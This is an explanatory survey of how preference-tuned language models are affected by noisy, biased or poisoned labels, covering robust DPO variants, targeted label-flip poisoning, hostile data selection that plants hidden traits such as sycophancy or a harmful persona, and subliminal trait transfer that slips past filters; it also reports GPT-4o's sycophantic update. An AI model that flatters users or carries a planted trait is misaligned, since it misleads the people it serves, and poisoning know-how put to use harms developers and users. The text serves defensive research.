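Strategic voters hold real preferences but overstate them. Suppose that 90 of 100 annotators pick the terse answer 47% of the time, while the other ten honestly prefer it 70% of the time. Honest labels would favour the terse answer 49.3% of the time. If the ten always vote for it, the rate rises to 52.3% and the terse answer wins the majority. Their strategy can't be detected from any single vote, because they might have cast each one honestly. They control only their own labels and usually can't see anyone else's, so a strong contamination model would overstate what they can do.

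### When every label leans slightly

A bias shared by all annotators is easy to mistake for a small fraction of bad labels. Suppose all annotators like flattery a little, so that a flattering response seems 0.2 better on the reward scale than it is. If the worse response in the close comparison is the flattering one, support for the better response falls from 52% to 47%. A source that always picks the worse response would have to supply 9.6% of the labels to have the same effect.

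The two cases give the same observed rate, but only one contains bad records. Trimming, downweighting and comparing annotators all work only if bad records differ from good ones. In the other case, every annotator is slightly off in the same direction, so there is nothing to remove, and hiring more annotators with the same taste doesn't help. Training can also make the problem worse, because a model that learns to seek reward may flatter far more than any response in the data.

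OpenAI's GPT‑4o update of 25 April 2025 is a partial example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The follow-up, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

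This account fits a bias shared among raters better than a fraction of false labels, since OpenAI attributes the problem to honest feedback and how it used that feedback. It is weaker evidence about preference labels in particular, because a thumbs-up rates one response instead of choosing between two. OpenAI's explanations also don't measure how strongly the ratings favoured flattery, and the company attributes part of the problem to how it balanced the signals.

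Software bugs can also bias labels on a large scale. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the release. A method that assumed 5% of the labels were bad would not have protected against this.

### Undoing random flips

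The correction for random flips at a known rate can also go into the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for DPO with the method that appeared earlier as rDPO. Let L be the DPO loss on the recorded label and L′ the loss if that label were reversed. Robust DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L-\varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

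Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on the true label, so the method doesn't need to identify which labels are false. In the kettle example, with a margin of 1.5 and ε at 5%, a correct record has a corrected loss of 0.118 and a reversed one has 1.785. Weighting these by 95% and 5% gives 0.201, which is the plain DPO loss on the correct label.

Since reversing a label at margin m adds m to the loss, this simplifies to

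$$L_{\text{robust}}=L-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

TPO, the method with separate radii, uses L + ρ_S m for positive margins, so its margin term has the opposite sign from robust DPO's. Robust DPO pushes margins up to restore evidence that it assumes flips have already weakened, while TPO holds them down because users may later reverse the preference. An older method, conservative DPO, averages the two losses as (1 − ε)L + εL′, which equals L + εm. Practitioners adopted it for noisy labels, but it further shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO gives a biased estimate of the clean loss.

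Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a model that is linear in d known features, the error after n records is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

The first factor is the penalty for using the correction, which rises from 1.11 at a flip rate of 5% to 5 at 40%. The theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice it is tuned by cross-validation. The corrected loss also falls without limit as the margin grows. If each pair has a single label, a flexible model can keep reducing the loss by increasing the margin for every label, including the false ones.

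### Letting extreme records fade

Under Robust DPO, a false label can still strongly influence a model that is right. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, in which that influence falls to zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly, a property statisticians call redescending.

Plain DPO weights a record by σ(−m), where m is the margin in favour of the recorded label. Hölder-DPO multiplies this weight by σ(m)^γ, where σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the recorded label and the developer chooses γ. With γ at 1, the weight is σ(−m)σ(m).

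| Margin in favour of the recorded label | Plain DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne present a theorem that plain DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO all lack this property. The theorem is clearly right about the first two but looks wrong about Dr. DPO, whose formula also multiplies each record's push by the model's probability for the recorded label, raised to the power 1/β′. Its only other change is to rescale every record's push by the same factor, so the influence of one extreme record among many ordinary ones fades in the same way.

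Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are false and ranks the most suspicious ones. Both steps assume, like the earlier method for estimating ε, that a model fitted to clean data would give false records a probability close to zero. Reversed preference labels often break that assumption, which suits reversals of clear preferences but fails on close calls. In the 52% comparison, for example, a flipped label has an average probability of 0.50, the same as an honest one.

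Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne applied the method to Anthropic's HH dataset and found substantial noise. Removing the labels it flagged improved the results of several alignment methods. As with Dr. DPO, though, the method may flag honest minority preferences as errors.

### A flip rate for each pair

An annotator is more likely to slip on two long, similar answers than on a choice between vinegar and steel wool. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip probability, ε_x. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

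$$L_{\text{FA}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

where p is the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly preferred. The bracket is the probability of seeing this label after a possible flip.

A small logistic model estimates ε_x from three kinds of features:

- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths;
- how probable the language model finds the responses, as a rough guide to how hard they are to read;
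- the rewards that DPO implies for them, including the gap between the two.

Training begins with a warm-up, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorise false labels. The method then uses what the language model has learned to fit the flip model, and afterwards alternates between updating the two models.

Plain DPO gives a weight of 0.82 to a record whose label the model contradicts by a margin of 1.5. FA-DPO gives the same record a weight of 0.63 if the estimated flip probability is 5% and 0.07 if it is 40%. At 50%, the record has no effect because its label carries no information. Above 50%, the weight is negative, and training pushes the model toward the response labeled as rejected.

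That last step is risky if the estimate is wrong, and the labels alone can't confirm that it's right. If 52% of labels favor one response, people could be nearly indifferent, or 80% of them could prefer that response and 47% of the labels could have been flipped. FA-DPO separates these cases only by assuming that flips follow its chosen features, and its consistency guarantee requires an accurate estimate of the flip probability.

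The features also rule out shared bias, such as annotators reliably favouring the longer answer. They stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the flip probability can depend on how much the lengths differ but not on which response is longer.

### What annotators fail to notice

A developer might try to catch altered labels by showing annotators their recorded choices. Wu tested something close to this with 50 participants, using a psychology method called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and most didn't notice when the experimenter handed them the other photograph.

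Wu's participants read a conversation, chose the better of two AI responses and explained their choice on the next page. On four trials each, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their explanations for the swapped responses were as long as their other explanations and took about as much time. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

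This finding suggests that annotators who review or justify their recorded choices will probably miss most changes that somebody else has made. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because the participants had already made their choices and a normal pipeline would have stored them correctly. The page also showed one response with no A or B label, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of noise, although some of that gap may be real disagreement.

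Wu gave a similar test to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. After each model chose a response, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Several models seem to have rejected the false report by rereading their own reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Models were also more likely to accept the false report when their original preference was weak. They gave in to pressure far more often. When Wu reported the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time.

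### Reward models trained on swapped labels

To see what undetected swaps would do, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) as reward models on the HH dataset, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. Randomly swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma.

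Random flips should shrink the reward gap between responses even with unlimited data, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. At a flip rate of 16.3%, for example, an 82% preference looks like a 72% one, and the reward gap falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Halving every reward leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but it matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward is weighed against a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Halving the reward is then like doubling the penalty.

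This helps explain why the damage hardly showed up in ordinary accuracy tests. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa still ranked over 61% of pairs correctly with 30% swapped. But the rankings did change, with 11% of preferences reversed when 10% of the labels were swapped and 44% when half were. Rewards also followed length more closely as the labels became less informative.

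Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as corruption grew. It disappeared at 50%, because with half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about which response is better. The corrupted reward model still gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have believed that selection was working.

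The halving points apply only to random swaps. In a separate test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest gaps left most of it intact. For DeBERTa, the share of reversed preferences was 40% in the first case and 23% in the second. If honest mistakes cluster on close comparisons, tests with random swaps may understate their harm. The pattern is surprising, because false labels on clear comparisons contradict the rest of the data more strongly. It also rests on two models and one dataset.

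### Flips chosen to steer the model

An attacker who has the finished dataset can choose each label flip for its effect on training. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker can flip labels but can't add records or edit text, and wants the trained model to behave like a particular target model. The paper analyses log-linear DPO, where the model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising constant.

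In this setting, flipping a label always shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses. This shift is the same whatever the model has learned so far. At a margin of 1.5, the correct label pushes along v with a weight of 0.18, while the reversed label pushes the other way with a weight of 0.82, so the flip makes a total change of 1. At a margin of 4, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, and the total change is again 1.

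This constancy lets the attacker plan the whole attack before training begins, since the effects of separate flips simply add up. It also limits what the attacker can do. If the features have length at most 1, no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β, so the attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, where g† is the gradient that the clean data would produce at the target model. The attacker has to cancel this gradient. Since it is a sum over all the records, a dataset twice as large generally requires about twice as many flips. Some targets may be out of reach altogether, because the available pairs may not have feature differences in the right directions. Deciding whether a successful set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, although approximate attacks can still work.

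### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

The constant shift also helps the defender. Reversing a label turns v into −v, which has the same length, so a developer can compute the largest possible effect of each flip even if the data is already corrupted. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this in a method called Trim-K, which gives each pair the score β‖v‖, removes the K highest-scoring pairs and trains on the rest. The developer must choose a K at least as large as the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps the highest-scoring pairs but gives them less weight.

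Trim-K makes no attempt to find false labels. It removes pairs with very different features whether or not anyone has touched them, and leaves a false label in place if the two responses have similar features. Its guarantee has two parts. With N records, and δ for the highest score among the pairs that remain, the gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

$$B_{\text{clean}}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

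B_clean is the error from discarding good data, and the other term limits what the surviving flips can do.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 labels may be false, the 500 highest scores average 1.5, and δ is 1.2. The flips that survive trimming can then shift the gradient by at most 0.063, compared with at most 0.075 for the worst 500 flips without any defence. Trimming improves this guarantee only if B_clean is below 0.012. Yang and colleagues' general formula allows B_clean to be as high as 0.135, so the theorem doesn't establish that Trim-K beats plain DPO in the worst case, and they say that their bounds don't rank the methods.

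Yang and colleagues tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, and flipped 30% of the labels to make the test severe. They trained a log-linear model on features from a frozen text encoder. The table shows how far each model's choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of plain DPO trained on clean labels, measured as a KL divergence (lower is better). The "penalty" is an extra term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

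| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
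| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KL-DPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO does best under random flips, the case it was designed for, and worst under the targeted attack, where it ends up nearly four times as far from the clean model as plain DPO. The simplified formula suggests why. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, robust DPO adds 0.75 to the weight of every record, which pushes the model further toward each recorded label. The extra push compensates for flips that only weaken the true preference, but if an attacker has reversed the overall preference, it strengthens the reversal.

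Yang and colleagues explain that Dr. DPO fails in a similar way. It gives more weight to labels that the model fits easily, so if the attacker's labels are easy to fit, it downweights the honest labels that contradict them.

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack didn't concentrate on those pairs, so trimming removed only 42% of the flipped labels, along with many good ones, and the result was worse than with no defence. The penalty helped much more, and adding trimming to it reduced the distance by a further 9%.

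Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO stay closest to clean DPO under the targeted attack, although they were designed for changes in users. Their distance from clean DPO is about 0.1 in every column, including the one with no flips, so they probably resist the attack because they learn less from labels in general, not because they detect false ones.

### When the assumed number of flips is wrong

The zeros for Trim-K and robust DPO in the column without flips overstate how well these methods handle clean data, because the developer in that test knew the data was clean. When Yang and colleagues assumed 48,000 flips in clean data, Trim-K moved 0.018 away from clean DPO and Soft-Trim-K moved 0.007. By comparison, actually flipping 30% of labels at random moved undefended DPO by 0.041. If the developer assumes too few flips, the guarantee no longer applies.

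They also ran a targeted attack on 20% of the labels in three smaller datasets of 6,000 pairs and varied the share that the developer assumed was false. This test used only two responses per prompt, so its distances can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Trim-K, assuming 0% | Trim-K, assuming 32% | With penalty, assuming 0% | With penalty, assuming 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
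| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| HH | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Without the penalty, removing more pairs did more harm, even though a fifth of the labels were false, but the assumed share of false labels hardly mattered once the penalty was added. Yang and colleagues also used held-out data to choose the best share for each method. In eight of nine runs, plain Trim-K did best when it removed nothing. Across all the methods, only 15 of the 36 chosen shares reached the true 20%, so a share that works well is a poor guide to how many labels an attacker flipped. Choosing the share also required a model trained on clean labels for comparison, which a developer under attack wouldn't have.

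The case for defence is weaker when attacks are small. With 5% of the labels flipped, undefended DPO moved by 0.010 to 0.015 across the three datasets, while Trim-K with the penalty moved by 0.024 to 0.039, so the penalty did more damage than the attack. A developer who expects an attacker to flip at most a few percent of the labels might reasonably leave out the penalty, at least for models this simple. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a very small network, but their guarantees don't cover it.

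### Corruption before or after privacy noise

Some label noise is deliberate and benign. To protect annotators' privacy, a developer can have each person's device reverse their label with a known probability before sending it. Nobody can then be sure which label any one annotator chose, and the developer corrects for the noise in training, as robust DPO does.

Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that such noise makes some attacks more damaging, depending on whether the noise or the attack comes first. Suppose the true rate is 82%, an adversary can lower a rate by five percentage points, and the device reverses 25% of labels.

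| Step | Adversary acts before the noise | Adversary acts after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 82% | 82% |
| After the first change | 77% (adversary) | 66% (noise) |
| After the second change | 63.5% (noise) | 61% (adversary) |
| After the developer's correction | 77% | 72% |

If the adversary acts before the noise is added, the noise weakens false and true labels alike, and the correction restores both. But the noise doesn't weaken false labels introduced afterward, so the correction doubles their effect.

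The doubling is the same effect that magnified an intruder's flips after honest mistakes. The factor is 1/(1 − 2f), where f is the probability that the device reverses a label. Zhou and colleagues expect the factor to be unavoidable when the data covers every direction of the feature space, but suspect that better analysis could reduce it to its square root when coverage is weaker. They also saw a difference between the two orders in experiments with GPT2-large, a model their linear theory doesn't cover.

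Whether labels are corrupted before or after the privacy noise is added depends on the adversary. An annotator who lies does so before the device adds noise, while an intruder who edits the collected file does so afterwards. Stronger privacy therefore doesn't change the error floor set by dishonest annotators, but it gives the developer more reason to guard the file. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm is the same in both cases and doesn't require knowing which one applies.

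## How prompts are chosen and who writes the responses

Even if every label is correct, the choice of prompts and responses can still mislead a model.

### A changed mix and a missing topic

In the running example, medical questions make up 2% of the 10,000 prompts but 20% of what users will ask. A developer who expects this can give each record with a medical question a weight of 10 and every other record a weight of about 0.82. This makes the results noisier, since an average with these weights is about as uncertain as one over 3,770 equally weighted records. The model also still has only 200 records to learn about medicine from.

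If the data contains no medical questions, multiplying their weight by ten does nothing, and the existing records may not be enough to determine which of two very different reward models is right. Suppose a reward model scores responses on accuracy and confident tone, with weights a and b. In every pair in the data, the more accurate response is also the more confident one, by one unit on each scale, and it wins 82% of the time. This fixes a + b at 1.5 but does not determine a − b. On medical questions the accurate answer is often the more cautious one, and in those cases a − b determines which response scores higher. A model that rewards only accuracy and one that rewards only confidence fit the data equally well, yet they rank those medical answers in opposite orders.

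No reweighting can separate the two models, because every record gives the same information. If the accurate answer won 82% of 200 medical records, they would determine a − b to within about 0.4. A Wasserstein set can include medical prompts that nobody collected, but it can't supply the preferences of the people who would write them, so somebody has to collect the missing prompts.

### Distributionally robust RLHF

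Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, try to prepare a model for prompts that differ from those in training. (Mandal also led the earlier work on corrupted data, but this method is a different one.) They put a total-variation set around the training distribution and use it twice, because training with a separate reward model has two steps. In the first, the adversary chooses a distribution D of whole records:

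$$\min_r\;\max_{D:\;\mathrm{TV}(D,D_{\text{src}})\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the second step, the language model π writes its own responses, so the adversary can change only the prompts:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{D:\;\mathrm{TV}(D,D_{\text{src}})\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

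In the reward step, the adversary therefore has more power than the aim requires, because it can favour records with odd labels as easily as records with unusual prompts. The policy step matches the aim, but it compares rewards across prompts to find the worst ones, and preference pairs determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a medical question would change no predicted preference, but it would make the policy step treat medical questions as easy. The team's DPO version avoids this because it uses only differences between responses to the same prompt.

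The algorithm finds the worst weights separately for each small batch of records. It can only reweight the records in the batch, so it can handle a change in the mix of records but not a missing topic. The worst weighting takes a share ρ of the weight from the records with the lowest losses and gives it to the record with the highest loss. In a batch of 64 with ρ at 0.2, that record gets 22% of the weight. If 5% of the labels are false, 96% of such batches contain at least one mislabeled record, which could easily be the one with the highest loss.

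Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 records from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested it on other datasets. On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, a gain within the uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. In one run that they break down by subset, most of the reasoning gain came from one of seven subsets.

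The average fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4%, about what guessing would give, at a radius of 1.0. They attribute the drop to the very large class of shifts that the model then has to withstand. The damage probably happens because one record receives 40% or more of each batch's weight. Runs also differed a lot. One run at 0.4 scored at least 71% on every reasoning subset, while the average reasoning score over five runs was 52.1%.

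The DPO version held up better. HHH Alignment and MT Bench are the two unfamiliar datasets in this table.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Robust, ρ = 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The gains on MT Bench are real but small. In the first column, accuracy on familiar prompts rises with the radius, which is odd because protection against new prompts should reduce it somewhat. At a radius of 1.0 the set contains every possible weighting, so the model learns only from the hardest record in each batch, yet it still beats plain DPO by 3.6 points on the dataset it was trained on. Plain DPO may have learned too little from hard records in this setup, in which case the improvement is weak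 evidence of robustness to prompt shift. The reinforcement-learning version gained between one and two points on each of the two unfamiliar datasets at a radius of 0.1, and lost slightly on both at 0.2.

### Moving groups instead of records

A developer who knows each record's group can let the adversary change only the mix of groups, as TPO's group radius does. The adversary then can't pick out mislabeled records within a group.

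In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues built a method of this kind called group-robust preference optimization. It trains for the group that the model currently serves worst and needs group labels, as Jin, Hu and Paschalidis note in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026). Developers often don't have those labels. MaxMin-RLHF, which Sahu and Wells describe in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2026), estimates the groups from the data instead. It fits a mixture of reward models, then trains the language model to do as well as possible under whichever one scores it lowest.

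A group's loss can be high because its annotators disagree with each other. If they agree only 55% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 on that group, compared with 0.47 on a group that agrees 82% of the time. Training on the group with the highest loss would keep adding weight to the first group even when the model had nothing left to learn from it. It would also add weight to a group of dishonest annotators. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group would fix the first problem but not the second.

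Sahu and Wells study users whose preferences differ from the annotators', without using groups. Xu and colleagues' slow learning rate left open whether robust training itself slows learning. Sahu and Wells prove that, in favourable conditions, the squared error of Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO shrinks in proportion to d/n, as it does without any robustness, so the slower rate came from the earlier proof rather than from robust training.

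### Steering a model by choosing true records

A curator who only deletes records can reverse what a model learns from the data. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the same two responses, and 820 prefer the better one. A curator who discards 641 of those 820 records leaves 179 votes for the better response and 180 for the worse.

This crude version works on one comparison at a time and would be easy to notice. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, found a way to give a model a general trait by selecting records that seem to have nothing to do with it. They call it logit-linear selection. The curator writes a system prompt s (a standing instruction to the model) that describes the trait, such as "You really love owls", and gives each record the score

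$$w=\big[\log P(y_w\mid x,s)-\log P(y_l\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\log P(y_w\mid x)-\log P(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where P is the probability that some existing model assigns to the response. The score measures how much the instruction increases that model's preference for the winning response. In the kettle example, suppose the vinegar and steel wool answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the instruction, and −41 and −44 with it. The gap grows from 2 to 3, so the record scores 1. The curator adjusts the scores for length, keeps the highest-scoring records and deletes the rest. The developer then trains on what is left, without the instruction.

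Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute this to a language model's log-probabilities being approximately linear. Each instruction corresponds to a vector with about 10,000 dimensions, as does each pair of prompt and response, and the log-probability is roughly the inner product of the two vectors. Even an unrelated record will therefore correlate slightly, positively or negatively, with almost any trait. If these correlations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they mostly cancel in 500 records picked at random from 10,000, and their sum is typically about 22 or -22. In the 500 highest-scoring records, the sum is about 1,030. Reversing a record's label also reverses the sign of its score, so the method selects favourable labels as well as favourable texts.

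The experiments first removed records directly related to the trait, according to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by one of the researchers. Models trained on English-only selections answered in another language, and other selections produced a harmful persona or a preference for an animal. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that did the scoring.

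In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. They selected 25,000 pairs to make models sycophantic and another 25,000 to make them misaligned, then ran DPO on five models, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait compared with both the untrained model and training on randomly chosen pairs.

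*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also reports that selecting for sycophancy from Tulu 2.5 made models more sycophantic. But when the researchers selected from the Olmo 3 pairs, in which a big model's response is preferred to a small model's, the models were hardly more sycophantic than those trained on a random subset. Sycophancy is already spread throughout those pairs, so there may be little left for selection to concentrate.

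A hostile curator's selection would not necessarily look suspicious, because curators routinely keep only a small part of a preference dataset. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap (2025)*, for example, recommends scoring every pair with a trained model and keeping only those with small reward gaps, to reduce training costs and improve alignment. A hostile curator would use a similar script but score the pairs differently.

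The table shows how large each kind of assumption would have to be to cover the selection of 25,000 pairs from 740,000.

| Assumption | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Huber contamination | No ε below 100% is enough |
| Total-variation contamination | ε of 97% |
| KL set around the full pool | ρ of 3.4 |
| KL set around the selected pairs | Infinite |

Selection is better described as reweighting than as contamination. Huber contamination can't remove honest records, and total-variation contamination needs a contaminated fraction so large that no guarantee holds. A curator who keeps a fraction α of the pool can multiply any record's share by at most 1/α, which is about 30 here. The distributions within that limit form the set used in the CVaR version of DRO. But this set is centred on the full pool, and the developer has only the selected pairs.

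Access to the original pool helps, because a developer can then train a second model on a random subset of it and compare the two models. If the curator discards only 5% of the records, a total-variation budget of 5% covers the attack, and bounds that allow for deletion still apply. Methods that search for false labels don't help, however many records the curator discards, because none of the labels are false.

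SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, inspects the selected data without the pool. It freezes a model and looks for an instruction that would make the dataset's preferences more likely. It first learns the instruction as a list of numerical vectors, then asks the model to repeat its own instructions in words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. For nearly all of the five models, at least one of three attempts produced text that let an independent model guess the hidden trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic instructions. The recovered text can include strange details, such as a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs" in one sycophantic instruction. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to produce a hidden trait, so the method's value on ordinary data is still unclear.

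### Poor responses and the meaning of β

Responses also enter DPO through its starting model. Developers first train this model on examples of good answers, then use a frozen copy as the reference. In 2024, before introducing Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of poor examples. They trained GPT-2 Large to write film reviews and mixed text from the untrained model into the examples, but left the preference data unchanged. After DPO, the model with poor examples had a lower reward at the same distance from its reference, although the gap closed once the models had moved more than about 10 in KL divergence.

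With only poor examples, a β of 0.01 did better than the usual 0.1. The best β also fell as they added more rejected responses to the examples in a similar test on Anthropic's HH dataset. Their explanation treats DPO as a search within a KL radius η of the reference model, with

$$\beta^*(\eta)=\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the reward under the reference model}}{2\eta}}$$

If the variance stays the same, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the radius 100 times larger. A developer who distrusts the reference model should therefore choose a small β, which lets training move further from it.

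Wu and colleagues describe this as robustness against a worst-case distribution, but their formula optimizes the language model to be the best distribution within the radius, so there is no adversary, as with Dr. DPO's pairwise objective. Their reading is still useful if one treats β as a choice about whether to trust the preference data or the reference model. A small β lets the preference data move the language model further from the reference, which helps if the reference is poor and hurts if the preference data is poor.

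Raising β can strengthen the preference a model learns from selected pairs, even though a large β seems the cautious choice when preference data is suspect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used logit-linear selection to choose 15,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences that favour a love of owls. Models barely acquired the preference at a β of 0.02, but raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it at every adapter size tested and in full training. The researchers suggest that constraints on training favour simple changes, and that a general liking for owls is simpler than thousands of separate adjustments.

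Feng and colleagues' result complicates the advice from Yang and colleagues' tests, where a penalty for moving away from the starting point was the best addition to DPO against targeted label flips. Feng and colleagues studied small preferences in a 1-billion-parameter model, so their result may not extend to every trait or penalty. But a developer can't assume that a setting that limits damage from false labels also limits damage from selection.

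Jin, Hu and Paschalidis apply DRO within individual responses. Their method, DRTO, splits each response into up to eight spans at points where the model was unsure of the next token, then gives more weight to the spans with the highest loss. On MATH-500, a set of difficult math problems, DRTO scored 4.4 points higher than the same training without reweighting. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the KL version gained 2.7 points, but ordinary supervised training reached the same score. The reweighting adds about 16% to training time. DRTO is applied to responses the model writes during training, so it helps with difficult reasoning steps but doesn't address recurring flaws in responses supplied by others.

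### Traits that pass through harmless responses

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up such habits from text that contains no sign of them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than before.

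The effect depends on the models. According to Stanford's reading-group slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a GPT-4.1 nano teacher in the original experiments passed its trait to a student built on the same model but not to one built on Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B among the models that have shown the effect. It attributes the effect to LoRA, which saves compute by training small added adapters instead of the model's own weights. An adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has.

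Feng and colleagues show that a teacher can pass its preference to a student without LoRA. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named cats 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with the smallest adapter. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. The researchers trace part of the earlier disagreement to a study that used one learning rate for every adapter size, which suited the larger adapters better.

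Number lists are an artificial case, but a variant called phantom transfer uses ordinary questions and answers. The teacher model has a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, and a second model that knows the target removes every answer in which it finds even a subtle hint of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, including students from other model families. Feng and colleagues mention follow-up work in which people and models could often identify the preference by reading those answers, so the filters failed partly because they missed some traces.

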